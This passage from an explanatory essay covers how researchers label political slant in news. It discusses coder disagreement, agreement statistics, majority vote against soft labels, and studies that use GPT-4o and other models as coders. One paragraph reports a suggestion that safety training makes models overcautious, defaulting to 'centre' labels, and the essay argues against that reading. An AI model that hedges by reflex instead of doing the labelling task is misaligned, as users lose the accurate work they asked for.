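When a rule seems unclear, researchers can rewrite it, randomly assign coders to the old or new version, and compare agreement on the same articles. Rules for quoted speech are good candidates for this test because projects treat it so differently. The FactNews coders gave it a separate label, Lin and colleagues' coders checked it for bias like any other text, and Trivedi and colleagues' coders ignored it unless the article relied on a single speaker or kept repeating one controversial remark. Without a rule, sensible coders could easily choose different policies. In FactNews, 145 of the 463 disagreements were between "factual" and "quotation", and a clearer rule might have settled many of them.

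Longer instructions aren't necessarily clearer. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* used 24 definitions and found an alpha of 0.40 among people who read a long definition and 0.35 among those who read a short one. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the overall alpha of 0.39 (95 percent confidence interval 0.34 to 0.44). The kind of bias mattered much more, with alpha reaching 0.56 for political bias.

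If the text is ambiguous, different coders should disagree about the same articles. A project can test this by giving new coders its most disputed articles, mixed with undisputed ones, and checking whether they disagree about the same ones. It can also test whether editing the text raises agreement. If coders agree more about the invented budget report when an editor puts "long-overdue relief" in quotation marks, the missing marks contributed to the disagreement.

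Discussion is a less useful test because it can end any kind of disagreement. Two of the three coders for *Visual Indicators* marked "curdling" in the phrase "a curdling economy", and all three later agreed that it was biased. The third coder may have overlooked the word, changed their mind or given way to the majority.

Researchers can test whether differing values explain coders' disagreement by calculating agreement within political groups and between them, on the same articles. If alpha is 0.6 among liberals and among conservatives but 0.3 across the two groups, values are the likely explanation. If all three figures are 0.3, politics probably isn't the main cause.

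Fan and colleagues' two coders overlapped very little on which passages of BASIL to mark. In discussion, the researchers saw that coders' values could affect their labels, because coders sometimes marked a policy they disliked as negative bias. A liberal might do so when an article mentions that a politician supports an anti-abortion law, while a conservative might see the same detail as neutral or even flattering. More careful reading won't fix this disagreement, so the instructions have to specify whose reaction counts.

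### What 0.67 and 0.80 mean

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised researchers to rely on labels with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. Many papers instead describe agreement in words, using a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Spinde and colleagues use it to call BABE's 0.39 fair. Landis and Koch admitted that their divisions were arbitrary, and Krippendorff's cut-offs are also conventions. He thought the standard should depend on how much harm a wrong conclusion could do.

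A kappa threshold is easier to judge as a rate of disagreement. If two coders each call half of all articles biased, they disagree on one article in ten at a kappa of 0.80 and on about one in six at 0.67.

The thresholds also describe the reliability of individual coders, but many projects average several coders' ratings. In the 2026 experiment, individual ratings had an alpha of 0.39, while the averaged ratings had an estimated reliability of 0.54. More coders would raise it further. If their errors are independent, the average of *k* coders has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one coder. For five coders with an *r* of 0.40, that is 0.77. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the coders share, and neither kappa nor alpha can detect one.

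FactNews shows how large such a mistake could be. When the linguist labeled a sentence biased and the computer scientist labeled it factual, the two judges who settled disputes mostly sided with the linguist. The final dataset has 558 biased sentences, and the computer scientist can have identified at most 294 of them. If Vargas and colleagues had hired two coders with the computer scientist's standard, kappa could have been close to 1, but the dataset would have missed nearly half of the sentences that the judges considered biased.

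## Deciding on a reference label when coders disagree

Suppose ten coders, six Democrats and four Republicans, read one sentence from the invented budget report: "Supporters said the long-overdue relief would bring employers back to the state." Five Democrats and one Republican mark the sentence biased. The other four coders, one Democrat and three Republicans, mark it not biased.

When coders disagree about a sentence, researchers need a way to decide on its reference label. They could take a majority vote, discard the sentence, have the coders discuss it, give some coders' labels more weight, or record the split. These procedures give different results, and it is hard to choose among them without first deciding what would make a label correct.

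### What "ground truth" could mean

The term "ground truth" comes from remote sensing, where it means measurements taken at ground level to check inferences from data collected at a distance. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* that in machine learning a ground truth always results from human choices, and that other choices would have produced a different one. For slant, at least four things could serve as the ground truth.

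The reference label could record a fact about the text. On this view, a sentence either is slanted or isn't, and coders who disagree can't all be right. Van der Velden and colleagues describe this as a standard assumption in text analysis, although they reject it. The best argument for it is that coders do make mistakes. Someone who doesn't notice that "long-overdue relief" lacks quotation marks has misread the sentence, and it would be odd to call that a different perspective. But ten coders could agree about every word and punctuation mark and still disagree about whether the phrase makes the sentence biased, and rereading the sentence won't settle that disagreement.

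The reference label could be the verdict of trained experts, as in BABE. Experts notice things that ordinary readers miss. Högberg and colleagues object that people who rely on experts tend to treat them as oracles, who are always right, or as sensors, which record neutrally. Medical experts are neither, since they disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgements. Experts on slant are in a weaker position, because their judgements have no later check comparable to surgery, which may show whether a radiologist was right about a tumour.

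A third candidate is the average reader's perception. *BiasLab* takes this approach, describing its labels as grounded in public perception. The approach makes sense if we measure slant because of its effect on the public. However, slant might affect readers who don't notice it, and readers may react to something other than slant. In a 2026 experiment described below, people's ratings of a statement's bias correlated at 0.71 with their ratings of how emotional it was.

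Finally, there may be no single right answer, only a range of perceptions. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. She argues that the variation carries information about ambiguous texts, uncertain coders and real differences of opinion, and that using a single label discards it. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that when coders legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target for a model rather than a noisy estimate of something else.

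But a distribution also depends on whom the project hired. If it had hired four Democrats and six Republicans, and each party's coders had still called the sentence biased at the same rate as before, the overall share would have been about 48 percent instead of 60.

No single view of disagreement seems right for every coding task. A coder can be wrong about whether a report quotes an opponent, because that is a matter of fact. Unfairness to opponents of a tax cut seems to be much more a matter of perception, unless the project writes a rule for deciding whether a phrase is unfair.

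### Inviting coders' views or imposing one

Projects can decide how to handle disagreement before coding starts. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive instructions, which ask for coders' own views, from prescriptive ones, which tell coders to apply one view set out in the guidelines. Descriptive labels work like survey responses, and projects can use prescriptive labels to train a system to follow a policy, such as a social media company's rules on hate speech.

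To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Percentage agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9 | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7 | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5 | 0.15 |

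Many bias datasets resemble the third group, whose coders had a question that sounded objective and a brief definition. These coders agreed with each other no more than people who had been asked for their opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues warn that leaving the choice open produces labels that neither record a range of beliefs in an interpretable way nor apply one belief consistently.

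In the 2026 experiment with 24 definitions, the long ones hardly raised agreement, but they weren't full guidelines. Rules for slant may also be harder to write than rules for hate speech.

The type of instructions determines what a disagreement means. Under prescriptive instructions, either a coder has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, so it makes sense to look for the right answer. Under descriptive instructions, the project set out to record differences in belief, so reducing them to one label defeats the purpose. But descriptive labels need many coders. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected views from 641 people and could cover only 15 texts.

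### Counting votes and discarding disputes

Majority vote labels a sentence biased if most coders call it biased. The usual defence is that if nine coders work independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. This assumes that there is a right answer and that coders don't share mistakes. Coders with a common political outlook tend to make the same mistakes, which undermines the second assumption even if the first is true.

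A majority label also doesn't record how close the vote was, so a detector is trained identically on a six-to-four split and a unanimous verdict. A six-to-four split is weak evidence about the wider public. If the population were evenly divided, random samples of ten would still produce at least six votes for "biased" 38 percent of the time.

Some researchers therefore discard disputed items. A project that required 80 percent agreement would drop the sentence. This is reasonable when choosing examples to train coders. But Plank objects that discarding disputed items when building a dataset wastes data, and cites evidence that models trained only on high-agreement items can perform worse.

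For political slant, the articles discarded because coders disagree are unlikely to be a random selection. In a pilot for *BiasLab*, five workers labelled each of 16 articles, and two experts then examined their disagreements. Workers often disagreed when an article's bias was implied through tone, framing or omission rather than stated. Discarding such articles would remove much of the subtle slant that makes a detector useful. It would also make the detector's test results look better than they should, because the test would contain mostly easy cases. In the main dataset, *BiasLab* kept the 30 disagreements between left and right labels but suggested holding them out of training.

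### Talking until the coders agree

Discussion is attractive because coders can explain their choices, and someone who has overlooked a word can say so. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, published in July 2026, gives a clear example. Before they talked, its three experienced coders had an alpha of 0.47 on which words were biased. One news statement they read, about the 2022 midterm elections, described the anti-abortion movement as "grappling" with whether its "greatest legal triumph" had led to political defeat. It also mentioned a "curdling economy" and said "Team Blue" (the Democrats) had made "a risky bet on abortion rights".

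| Words | Coder 1 | Coders 2 and 3 | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "grappling" | Marked | Marked | Biased |
| "Team Blue made a risky bet" | Marked | Marked | Biased |
| "greatest legal triumph" | Not marked | Marked | Biased |
| "curdling" | Not marked | Marked | Biased |
| "on abortion rights" | Marked | Not marked | Not biased |

After discussion, all three coders agreed on "greatest legal triumph" and "curdling". These decisions are plausible, but a majority vote would have produced the same ones. The procedure made this likely because words went to discussion when two coders had marked them. A word that only one coder had noticed had little chance of being chosen, however good that coder's reasons were.

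The final labels became the standard for an experiment with 214 Americans. Participants read nine statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, with one of six visual aids or none. The aids included highlights on biased words, a gauge showing low, medium or high bias, and the outlet's political rating. Participants then marked biased words in six statements about abortion without any help. Their average F1 score against the experts' labels was 0.51 if they had seen highlights, 0.53 if they had seen the gauge, and 0.43 if they had seen no aid. The other aids had no reliable effect on F1.

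Overall, participants found only 32 percent of the words the experts had labelled biased, although 76 percent of the words they marked were on the experts' list. Either ordinary readers miss most biased wording or the experts are oversensitive, depending on whose judgement is right. The gauge may illustrate the problem, since it improved F1 without clearly improving a separate measure of how well people told biased words from neutral ones. The researchers suggest that it taught people how many words to mark. They also accept that no method can establish a fully objective gold standard for bias.

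The outcome of discussing the budget sentence would depend on the instructions. If they exempt reported speech, the four coders who answered "not biased" can point to "Supporters said", and the other six should change their answer. Without such a rule, the label may depend on which coders are more persuasive or have more stamina.

### Weighting coders by estimated accuracy

Coders' votes need not count equally. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating how often the people who compile patient records make errors, even when nobody knows the patient's true condition. The method estimates the true answers and the error rates together.

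As Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) explain in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, the model assumes that each item *i* has a hidden true class *z*ᵢ, and that class *k* has frequency *π*ₖ. Each coder *j* has a table of probabilities *θ*ⱼ(*k*, *l*) of answering *l* when the true class is *k*. *DAiSEE* (2016) used the algorithm to label video clips for boredom and engagement. The algorithm has four steps.

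1. Make a first estimate of each item's true label from the coders' answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those estimates as correct and work out how common each label is and how often each coder gives each answer to each kind of item.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each true label. For item *i*, the probability of class *k* is proportional to *π*ₖ multiplied by *θ*ⱼ(*k*, *y*ᵢⱼ) for every coder *j*, where *y*ᵢⱼ is that coder's answer.
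4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers barely change.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when coders make different kinds of error, and it handles some of these well. For example, a strict coder might flag half of all biased sentences but only 2 percent of neutral ones. A "biased" answer from this coder raises the odds that the sentence is biased 25-fold, while a "not biased" answer lowers them by only about half. Majority vote would treat the two answers as equally informative.

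Political disagreement is different. Suppose the ten coders label many sentences and are equally careful. Each gives the reading typical of their party 90 percent of the time and makes a mistake the other 10 percent. The two parties' typical readings match on 60 percent of sentences and conflict on 40 percent, and each party considers half of the sentences biased.

Because there are more Democrats, the first estimates mostly follow the Democratic reading on disputed sentences. Step 2 therefore assigns Democrats a higher accuracy than Republicans, step 3 gives the Democrats' answers more weight, and the next round widens the gap. The algorithm ends up estimating each Democrat's accuracy at about 90 percent and each Republican's at about 58 percent (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). The Republicans are just as careful, but their estimate is lower because the algorithm scores them against the Democrats'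 answers.

A vote from a coder with accuracy *a* multiplies the odds of the chosen label by *a* / (1 − *a*), which is 9 for a Democrat and about 1.4 for a Republican. On the budget sentence, Democrats favour "biased" by four votes, which multiplies the odds of bias by 9⁴, or 6,561. Republicans favour "not biased" by two, which divides the odds by about 1.9. A six-to-four vote therefore gives odds of roughly 3,400 to 1 that the sentence is biased. If there had been six equally careful Republicans and four Democrats, the algorithm would have assigned the lower accuracy to the Democrats instead.

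*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the method assumes coders' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. That assumption fails here because coders who share a political outlook tend to depart from any single standard together. The algorithm doesn't use the text, so it can't distinguish a group of coders who are right from a group who merely agree.

Correcting the accuracy estimates isn't enough, because the algorithm would still treat the votes of five like-minded Democrats as independent. If the project measured accuracy only on sentences where the parties' readings match, every coder would score 90 percent, and the margin of two votes would still give odds of 9², or 81 to 1. An extension called GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is, but it still assumes one true label. Pullin and colleagues sensibly qualify the goal as finding the true class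 "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined".

### Keeping the whole distribution

The remaining option is to record that 60 percent of coders answered "biased" and 40 percent "not biased".

| Procedure | Result for the budget sentence |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Biased |
| Discarding items with less than 80 percent agreement | No label |
| Discussion | Not biased if the rules exempt reported speech, otherwise unpredictable |
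| Dawid and Skene's method | Biased, at odds of about 3,400 to 1 |
| Full distribution | 60 percent biased, 40 percent not |
| Full distribution, with equal weight for each party | 54 percent biased, 46 percent not |

A detector can learn from such a record, which researchers call a soft label. In place of the usual single answer, the training target is the distribution *p*, and the loss compares it with the model's predicted distribution *q*:

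KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*c*) log(*p*(*c*) / *q*(*c*))

The sum over the possible labels *c* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. For the budget sentence, a model that gives "biased" a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0, while one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of about 1.18. If the model is trained on the majority label instead, the loss is −log *q*(biased), which is about 0.51 at a probability of 0.6 and 0.01 at 0.99, so training pushes the probability toward 1.

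Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on three datasets, none of them about news. Accuracy against the majority label rose from 51.8 to 55.3 percent on ChaosNLI, where 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. It didn't change significantly on the datasets about the politeness of texts and the content of images. Divergence from people's answers fell on all three. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32 percent, but their results for the separate datasets give reductions of 32 percent for images, 16 for politeness and 13 for ChaosNLI, which average about 20.

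This comparison somewhat favours soft labels because it scores models on the same quantity that soft-label training minimises. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) gives the same warning about its own results, in which soft labels brought predictions closer to experts' answers but didn't significantly improve accuracy.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used a fairer test, also training models on ChaosNLI but checking whether the models were least certain about the items people disagreed on most. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's was 0.49 with majority labels and 0.64 with soft labels. A simpler alternative, making every training label slightly less certain by the same amount, never exceeded 0.49. Soft labels kept their advantage when Kohli trained on 80 of the 100 people's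 answers and tested against the other 20.

Kohli then reduced the number of coders per item to see how much of the improvement remained.

| Coders per item | Improvement kept in matching the distribution | Improvement kept in knowing which items divide people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Most news datasets have a handful of coders per item. None of these studies tested whether the pattern holds for slant. If it does, a handful of coders would be enough to make a detector less overconfident, but not to identify the most divisive articles reliably.

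Researchers can also score a detector on how closely it predicts the distribution of coders' answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference in which 15 teams submitted predictions. For answers on a numerical scale, the competition used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted answers would have to move to match the real ones. This suits a scale of slant because larger errors count for more. If every coder gives an article +1, a prediction of +2 is off by 1 and a prediction of +5 is off by 4.

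In a second task, teams had to predict how each coder would answer. Two teams then combined these predictions to get the overall distribution of answers. A political slant detector could use the same approach to report that most Democrats would probably call a sentence biased and most Republicans wouldn't, which is more informative than reporting that 60 percent of coders would.

### When someone needs one answer

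Anyone who has to act on coders' labels needs a single decision, even when the coders disagree. An editor, for example, must either publish a sentence or leave it out. Van der Velden and colleagues concede that multiple perspectives don't help a researcher who wants one label to learn from. Röttger and colleagues likewise recommend prescriptive labels for content moderation, where a company has to apply one policy to everyone.

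Still, people can make a decision without first reducing the coders' answers to a single label. Suppose an editor treats the 60 percent as the chance that a reader will find the sentence biased. If missing a biased sentence is three times as bad as a needless second look, the editor should look again whenever the figure exceeds 1 / (1 + 3), or 25 percent, so this sentence should get a second look. If a platform considers a wrongful public warning four times as bad as a missed one, its cut-off should be 4 / (4 + 1), or 80 percent, so the same sentence should not get a warning.

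A harder objection is that some coders read less carefully than others, and one who clicks at random adds as much to the distribution as one who reads closely. Plank accepts that some variation is error and calls separating error from legitimate variation an important open challenge.

One promising method is to have coders explain their labels. In VariErr, one of the datasets in Leonardelli and colleagues' competition, four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences, explained each label, and then judged whether each explanation supported its label. Labels are then judged by the reasons for them instead of by how many coders chose them. If one of the six coders who called the budget sentence biased had written only "I'm against tax cuts", the project could drop that answer, which would leave five votes out of nine. It would keep a lone coder's answer if the reason was good. Coders with strong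 political views may be too generous to explanations from their own side, so people from both parties should judge the explanations.

Most projects should probably write prescriptive rules for whatever they can define, such as reported speech, and keep the distribution of coders' labels for the rest. Plank urges dataset makers to release every coder's labels, at least for part of the data, so that others can combine them differently. Högberg and colleagues recommend building several reference labels for the same task and testing a model on each. They cite a classifier of the surface of Mars that was 74 percent accurate with 14 types of terrain and 92 percent accurate after researchers merged these into five. Which figure matters depends on whether someone choosing a landing site needs all 14 types. Developers of a bias detector could similarly report its accuracy against the majority vote,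 a party-balanced vote and expert labels. If it does well only against the majority vote, it may have learned the politics of the largest group of coders.

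## Using language models as coders

Braghieri and colleagues' two experts needed months to label a few thousand articles, while Haider and colleagues use a language model to label hundreds a day. This saves so much time that many recent projects use models for the coding and ask people to check only a sample.

### The procedure

Suppose a project wants a model to score the invented budget report.

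1. The researchers write a prompt that contains a definition of slant, the text of the report and the scale. The definition needs care, because models follow its wording more literally than people do.
2. They remove the outlet's name, unless the story is about the outlet.
3. They ask for a score in a fixed format, often with a short explanation.
4. They run the prompt several times, since a model chooses its words partly at random and may give a different score each time. They can also reduce the randomness through a setting called temperature.
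5. They have people score a sample of the same articles without seeing the model's answers, and compare the two sets of scores.

In step 3, the order of the explanation and the score matters because a model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and each depends on what came before. The score can draw on the explanation only if the explanation comes first. An explanation written after the score can't have influenced it and may be only a plausible justification.

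Some researchers treat the resulting labels as the measurement itself. Others use them to train a smaller, cheaper classifier, which then labels the rest of the news. This classifier learns the language model's mistakes and also makes some of its own.

### The Media Bias Detector

The largest project to label news articles directly is probably the Media Bias Detector, which Haider and colleagues described in *Science Advances* in September 2026. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label more than 140,000 articles that ten American and British publishers ran in 2024. The system has since expanded to cover 21 publishers.

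Haider and colleagues give GPT-4o one article at a time, without the publisher's name. In an earlier version of the paper, they explain that they also delete mentions of the publisher that aren't part of the story. They prompt the model, without worked examples, to write an analysis of the article's political lean and then score it from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican). A second prompt does the same for tone, from negative to positive. They don't ask for the lean of single sentences, because those ratings didn't seem reliable.

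The researchers tested consistency by running the prompts five times on 50 articles. The lean scores from different runs had an average correlation of 0.99, and 35 of the articles got the same score in all five runs. Then three doctoral students in communication scored 50 articles.

| | Correlation between students | Correlation between GPT-4o and students |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Tone | 0.77 | 0.79 |

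GPT-4o therefore agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other. This is a good result, but with only 50 articles, the 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-4o's agreement on lean runs from 0.68 to 0.89. The researchers also chose articles from every part of the scale, including the extremes. Coders can easily put a fierce attack on Republicans and a fierce attack on Democrats in the right order, so the correlation would probably be lower on an ordinary day's news. The correlation would also be the same if GPT-4o had scored every article one point closer to the Democrats than it did.

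The publishers' average scores correlate strongly with those from older methods. The R² is 0.98 with Budak and colleagues' crowd ratings and 0.95 with the Facebook sharing scale. An R² of 1 would mean that one set of scores perfectly predicts the other. As with the older measures, this correlation supports the ranking of the outlets but doesn't show that zero is in the right place.

The findings include results on both choice of subject and political lean. Articles about who was winning the 2024 election outnumbered those about all policy topics combined by more than four to one. *The New York Times* leaned Democratic on the environment but was fairly neutral on technology, while Fox News leaned Republican on both.

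GPT-4o scored the headlines separately, using the same prompts with the article's topic added. On average, the headlines leaned more Republican than the article text. In politics, the articles leaned slightly Democratic and the headlines were about neutral. In business and economics, the articles were about neutral and the headlines leaned Republican.

A headline may be too short to show much lean, which would pull its score towards 0. That could explain the politics headlines, but not the business ones. Haider and colleagues note that tone didn't shift similarly, and suggest that the difference may reflect editors' choices. They may be right, but their human checks covered articles, sentences, topics and events, not headlines, so GPT-4o might judge short texts differently. Having people score a few hundred headlines and articles separately would help settle the question.

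### Twelve years of television

A project can also combine the two uses of model labels. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, studied 408,464 news episodes that Fox News, MSNBC, CNN, ABC, CBS and NBC broadcast between January 2013 and March 2025. They split the transcripts into about 3.5 million segments of roughly 800 words, or about five minutes of airtime.

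GPT-4o scored 86,131 segments from 10,000 episodes, because scoring every segment would have cost too much. The scale ran from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), with 50 as neutral. Its instructions were to give the score first and then an explanation of fewer than 30 words, and they didn't define "liberal" or "conservative". A small neural network was trained on about half of these scores and then scored the remaining episodes. On the other half of GPT-4o's scores, the network's scores had a correlation with GPT-4o's of 0.90 for segments and 0.98 for whole episodes, where many of the errors average out.

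Three trained research assistants scored 250 segments, and the correlation between their average and GPT-4o's scores was 0.92. The researchers had again spread the sample across the scale, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. On segments that people had labelled for a different study, the correlation was 0.80. Agreement was about as good on broadcasts from after October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ends, so it can't have depended on the model having memorised the programmes.

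Dutta and colleagues also tried a version of Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrase method, and its scores correlated at only 0.23 with the research assistants'. This is a harsh test, because Gentzkow and Shapiro designed the method for whole newspapers, and a five-minute segment may contain very few of the phrases it counts.

The monthly median for Fox News ranged from 68 to 81 and rose after each election, whichever party won. MSNBC and CNN became more liberal during Donald Trump's first term and moved back towards the centre after Joe Biden's election, although MSNBC later became more liberal again. The three broadcast networks stayed close to 50, partly because they gave about three-quarters of their airtime to crime and to subjects outside the study's list of political topics.

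The researchers then read GPT-4o's explanations and drew eight features from them, such as support for Republican views, criticism of Democratic views and inflammatory language. Fox News supported Republican views in 70 percent of segments and criticised Democratic views in 62 percent. MSNBC criticised Republican views in 53 percent and supported Democratic views in 39 percent. Haider and colleagues' count of party mentions couldn't distinguish support from criticism.

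A simple formula based on the eight features accounts for 73 percent of the variation in GPT-4o's scores. This result is partly circular, since GPT-4o supplied the scores, the explanations and the feature labels. Dutta and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the research assistants' labels as a correction, and the six features about support, criticism and blame kept their direction and significance. The figures for inflammatory language are less dependable, because GPT-4o had flagged only 53 percent of the segments that the small network flagged as inflammatory.

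### Training a classifier on model-made labels

Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, tested whether models could replace the people who label sentences for loaded wording. They used three small open models that are now old: Zephyr 7B, OpenChat 3.5 and Llama 2 13B. For each new sentence, the prompt included eight similar sentences from BABE, each with its human label and an explanation written by GPT-4. The models' majority answer became the label. The resulting dataset, Anno-lexical, has 48,330 sentences, with equal numbers of biased and neutral sentences from each part of the political spectrum.

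The researchers trained one classifier on about 34,000 of these sentences and an identical one on about 3,000 sentences that BABE's experts had labelled. The table gives both classifiers' results on BABE and BASIL as Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 means perfect labels and 0 means labels no better than chance.

| Test | Trained on model labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| BABE: Matthews coefficient | 0.66 | 0.68 |
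| BABE: biased sentences it found | 81% | 77% |
| BABE: flagged sentences that were biased | 88% | 92% |
| BASIL: Matthews coefficient | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| BASIL: flagged sentences that were biased | 17% | 17% |
| Flags a neutral sentence after someone adds loaded words | 66% | 41% |
| Keeps its label after someone swaps one minority group for another | 85% | 90% |

The two classifiers did almost equally well on BABE, where the one trained on human labels had the advantage of training on the same dataset. The one trained on model labels did slightly better on BASIL, but both did badly, partly because they often flagged informational bias, which counted as a mistake in this test.

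The classifier trained on model labels raised more false alarms on BABE, and its answers changed more often after irrelevant edits, such as swapping one place name for another or replacing a person's name with a pronoun. It seems to react strongly to words like "shockingly", which helps it find loaded wording but makes it less precise.

Each model label also seems to be less useful than an expert label. When Horych and colleagues cut the training set to 3,000 sentences, the score on BABE fell from 0.66 to 0.64. Even with about eleven times as many labels, the models only came close to the experts. They also still depended on the experts, because the researchers used BABE both to choose the models and to supply the examples. Better models would probably narrow the gap. In the trial that selected the coders, GPT-4 Turbo scored as high as 0.83 and the three chosen models reached about 0.6, but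 the researchers left GPT-4 Turbo out because of its cost.

### War coverage and left, centre and right

Models have done worse in other comparisons. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, three researchers sorted headlines and Facebook posts about the Israel-Hamas war into seven categories, and GPT-5 labelled 2,961 of these texts. It matched the researchers' final label 55 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.34, about half the kappa between the researchers themselves. It tended to answer "unbiased" when a text was subtle or fitted one of the rarer categories.

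The researchers had guidelines in this test and GPT-5 didn't, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But guidelines may not have helped GPT-5. In a smaller trial in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, its accuracy was 68 percent without guidelines, 63 percent with them and 58 percent with guidelines and examples. The three figures come from samples of different sizes, so the decline may not be real.

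A smaller model that the researchers had trained on their own labels mistook a headline reporting Benjamin Netanyahu's words for the outlet's own opinion. It also wrongly labelled the sentence "There are terrorists in my house" as biased against Palestine, apparently because of the word "terrorists".

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, compared models with one another, without human labels. They collected about 22,000 BBC and *Guardian* articles on the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the years before them, and had three models label each article left, centre or right. For the BBC's coverage of Ukraine after the invasion, Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled 84 percent of articles centre and 12 percent left, while DeepSeek-V3 labelled 54 percent centre and 33 percent left. For the BBC's coverage of the Israel-Hamas war, a classifier based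 on BERT labelled 46 percent of articles right, compared with 5 percent for Gemini. Two of the three models labelled a *Guardian* photography feature, "A Russian Sami smokes some fish", as left.

Chandra and colleagues suggest that the models have different underlying worldviews. A simpler explanation is that the prompt deliberately didn't define the three labels. It isn't obvious what would count as a left-wing report on the invasion of Ukraine, and people given no definitions might disagree just as much.

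*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in any of these comparisons, although the leading companies have since released stronger ones. The study gave nine models 12,000 articles from Baly and colleagues' dataset, with equal numbers labelled left, centre and right, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 48 percent, and GPT-5 was just behind. Grok 4 got 43 percent, Llama 3.1 8B got 41 percent and DeepSeek-V3.2 got 37 percent. The commercial models, which also included Gemini 3 Pro, all chose "centre" more often than it appears in the dataset's labels.

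Kennedy and colleagues think safety training may make models overcautious. But most of the dataset's labels probably describe the outlet rather than the article, and partisan outlets publish many neutral articles, so even a perfect coder would choose "centre" more often than it appears in these labels. GPT-4o, an older model, did much better in Haider and colleagues' test, where the labels came from people who had read the articles. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that models can't judge slant.

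### Scores that change with a name

A model may judge a text partly by its source. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) tested this by repeating, with language models, an Austrian experiment originally done with human coders. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 label 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos as positive, neutral or negative towards immigration. Each model saw each statement five times, once without a party name and once with each of four party names. For example, the "We" in "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could become "We Greens".

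Adding the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by about 14 percentage points. Adding the far-right Freedom Party's name lowered it by 16 points and raised the chance of a "negative" label by 17. The names of the two centrist parties had smaller effects. People in the original experiment had reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that names affect models more than people. Using the original study's statistical method, they estimate that the Greens' name raised "positive" labels by 46 points for models and 22 for people. But they estimate the same effect at 14 points with their more cautious method, so its size is very uncertain. Models also answer more consistently than people, which can make an effect look larger with the original study's kind of method. The finding that names affect models is much more secure than the comparison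 with people.

Coders are sometimes right to consider the party's name. A "modern" immigration policy probably means something different to the Freedom Party than to the Greens, and a coder who wants to know what the party intends should take that into account. But a project that measures the slant of a text needs the same text to get the same score, whichever party it is attributed to.

The two Llama models gave almost identical answers in all ten runs, but party names still changed their labels, so repeated runs won't reveal this problem.

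A more recent experiment, *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), had models play Spanish citizens reading posts on X. Support for a post fell when it carried the name of any of three party leaders. On a scale from −1 to +1, the drop was 0.19 for Santiago Abascal of the radical right and 0.10 for each of the other two. This is only indirect evidence about coding, because a model that imitates voters is supposed to react to names.

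No published experiment seems to have varied the outlet's name on news articles and had a recent model score their slant. The name could plausibly affect the scores, since GPT-4 could reproduce many of Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings from web addresses alone. A researcher could easily test this by submitting the budget report three times in separate sessions, attributed to Fox News, to *The New York Times* and to no named outlet. The earlier versions would not affect the model's later scores, as they could with a human coder, who would remember them.

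### The politics of the model

Studies that give language models political questionnaires often find that the answers lean left. To investigate whether this lean also affects how models score news, Dutta and colleagues gave four more models the same prompts as GPT-4o and had them score the 10,000 episodes it had labelled. They chose models with different reputations.

| Model | Political lean in earlier studies | Scores compared with GPT-4o's |
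|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Conservative | More extreme at both ends |
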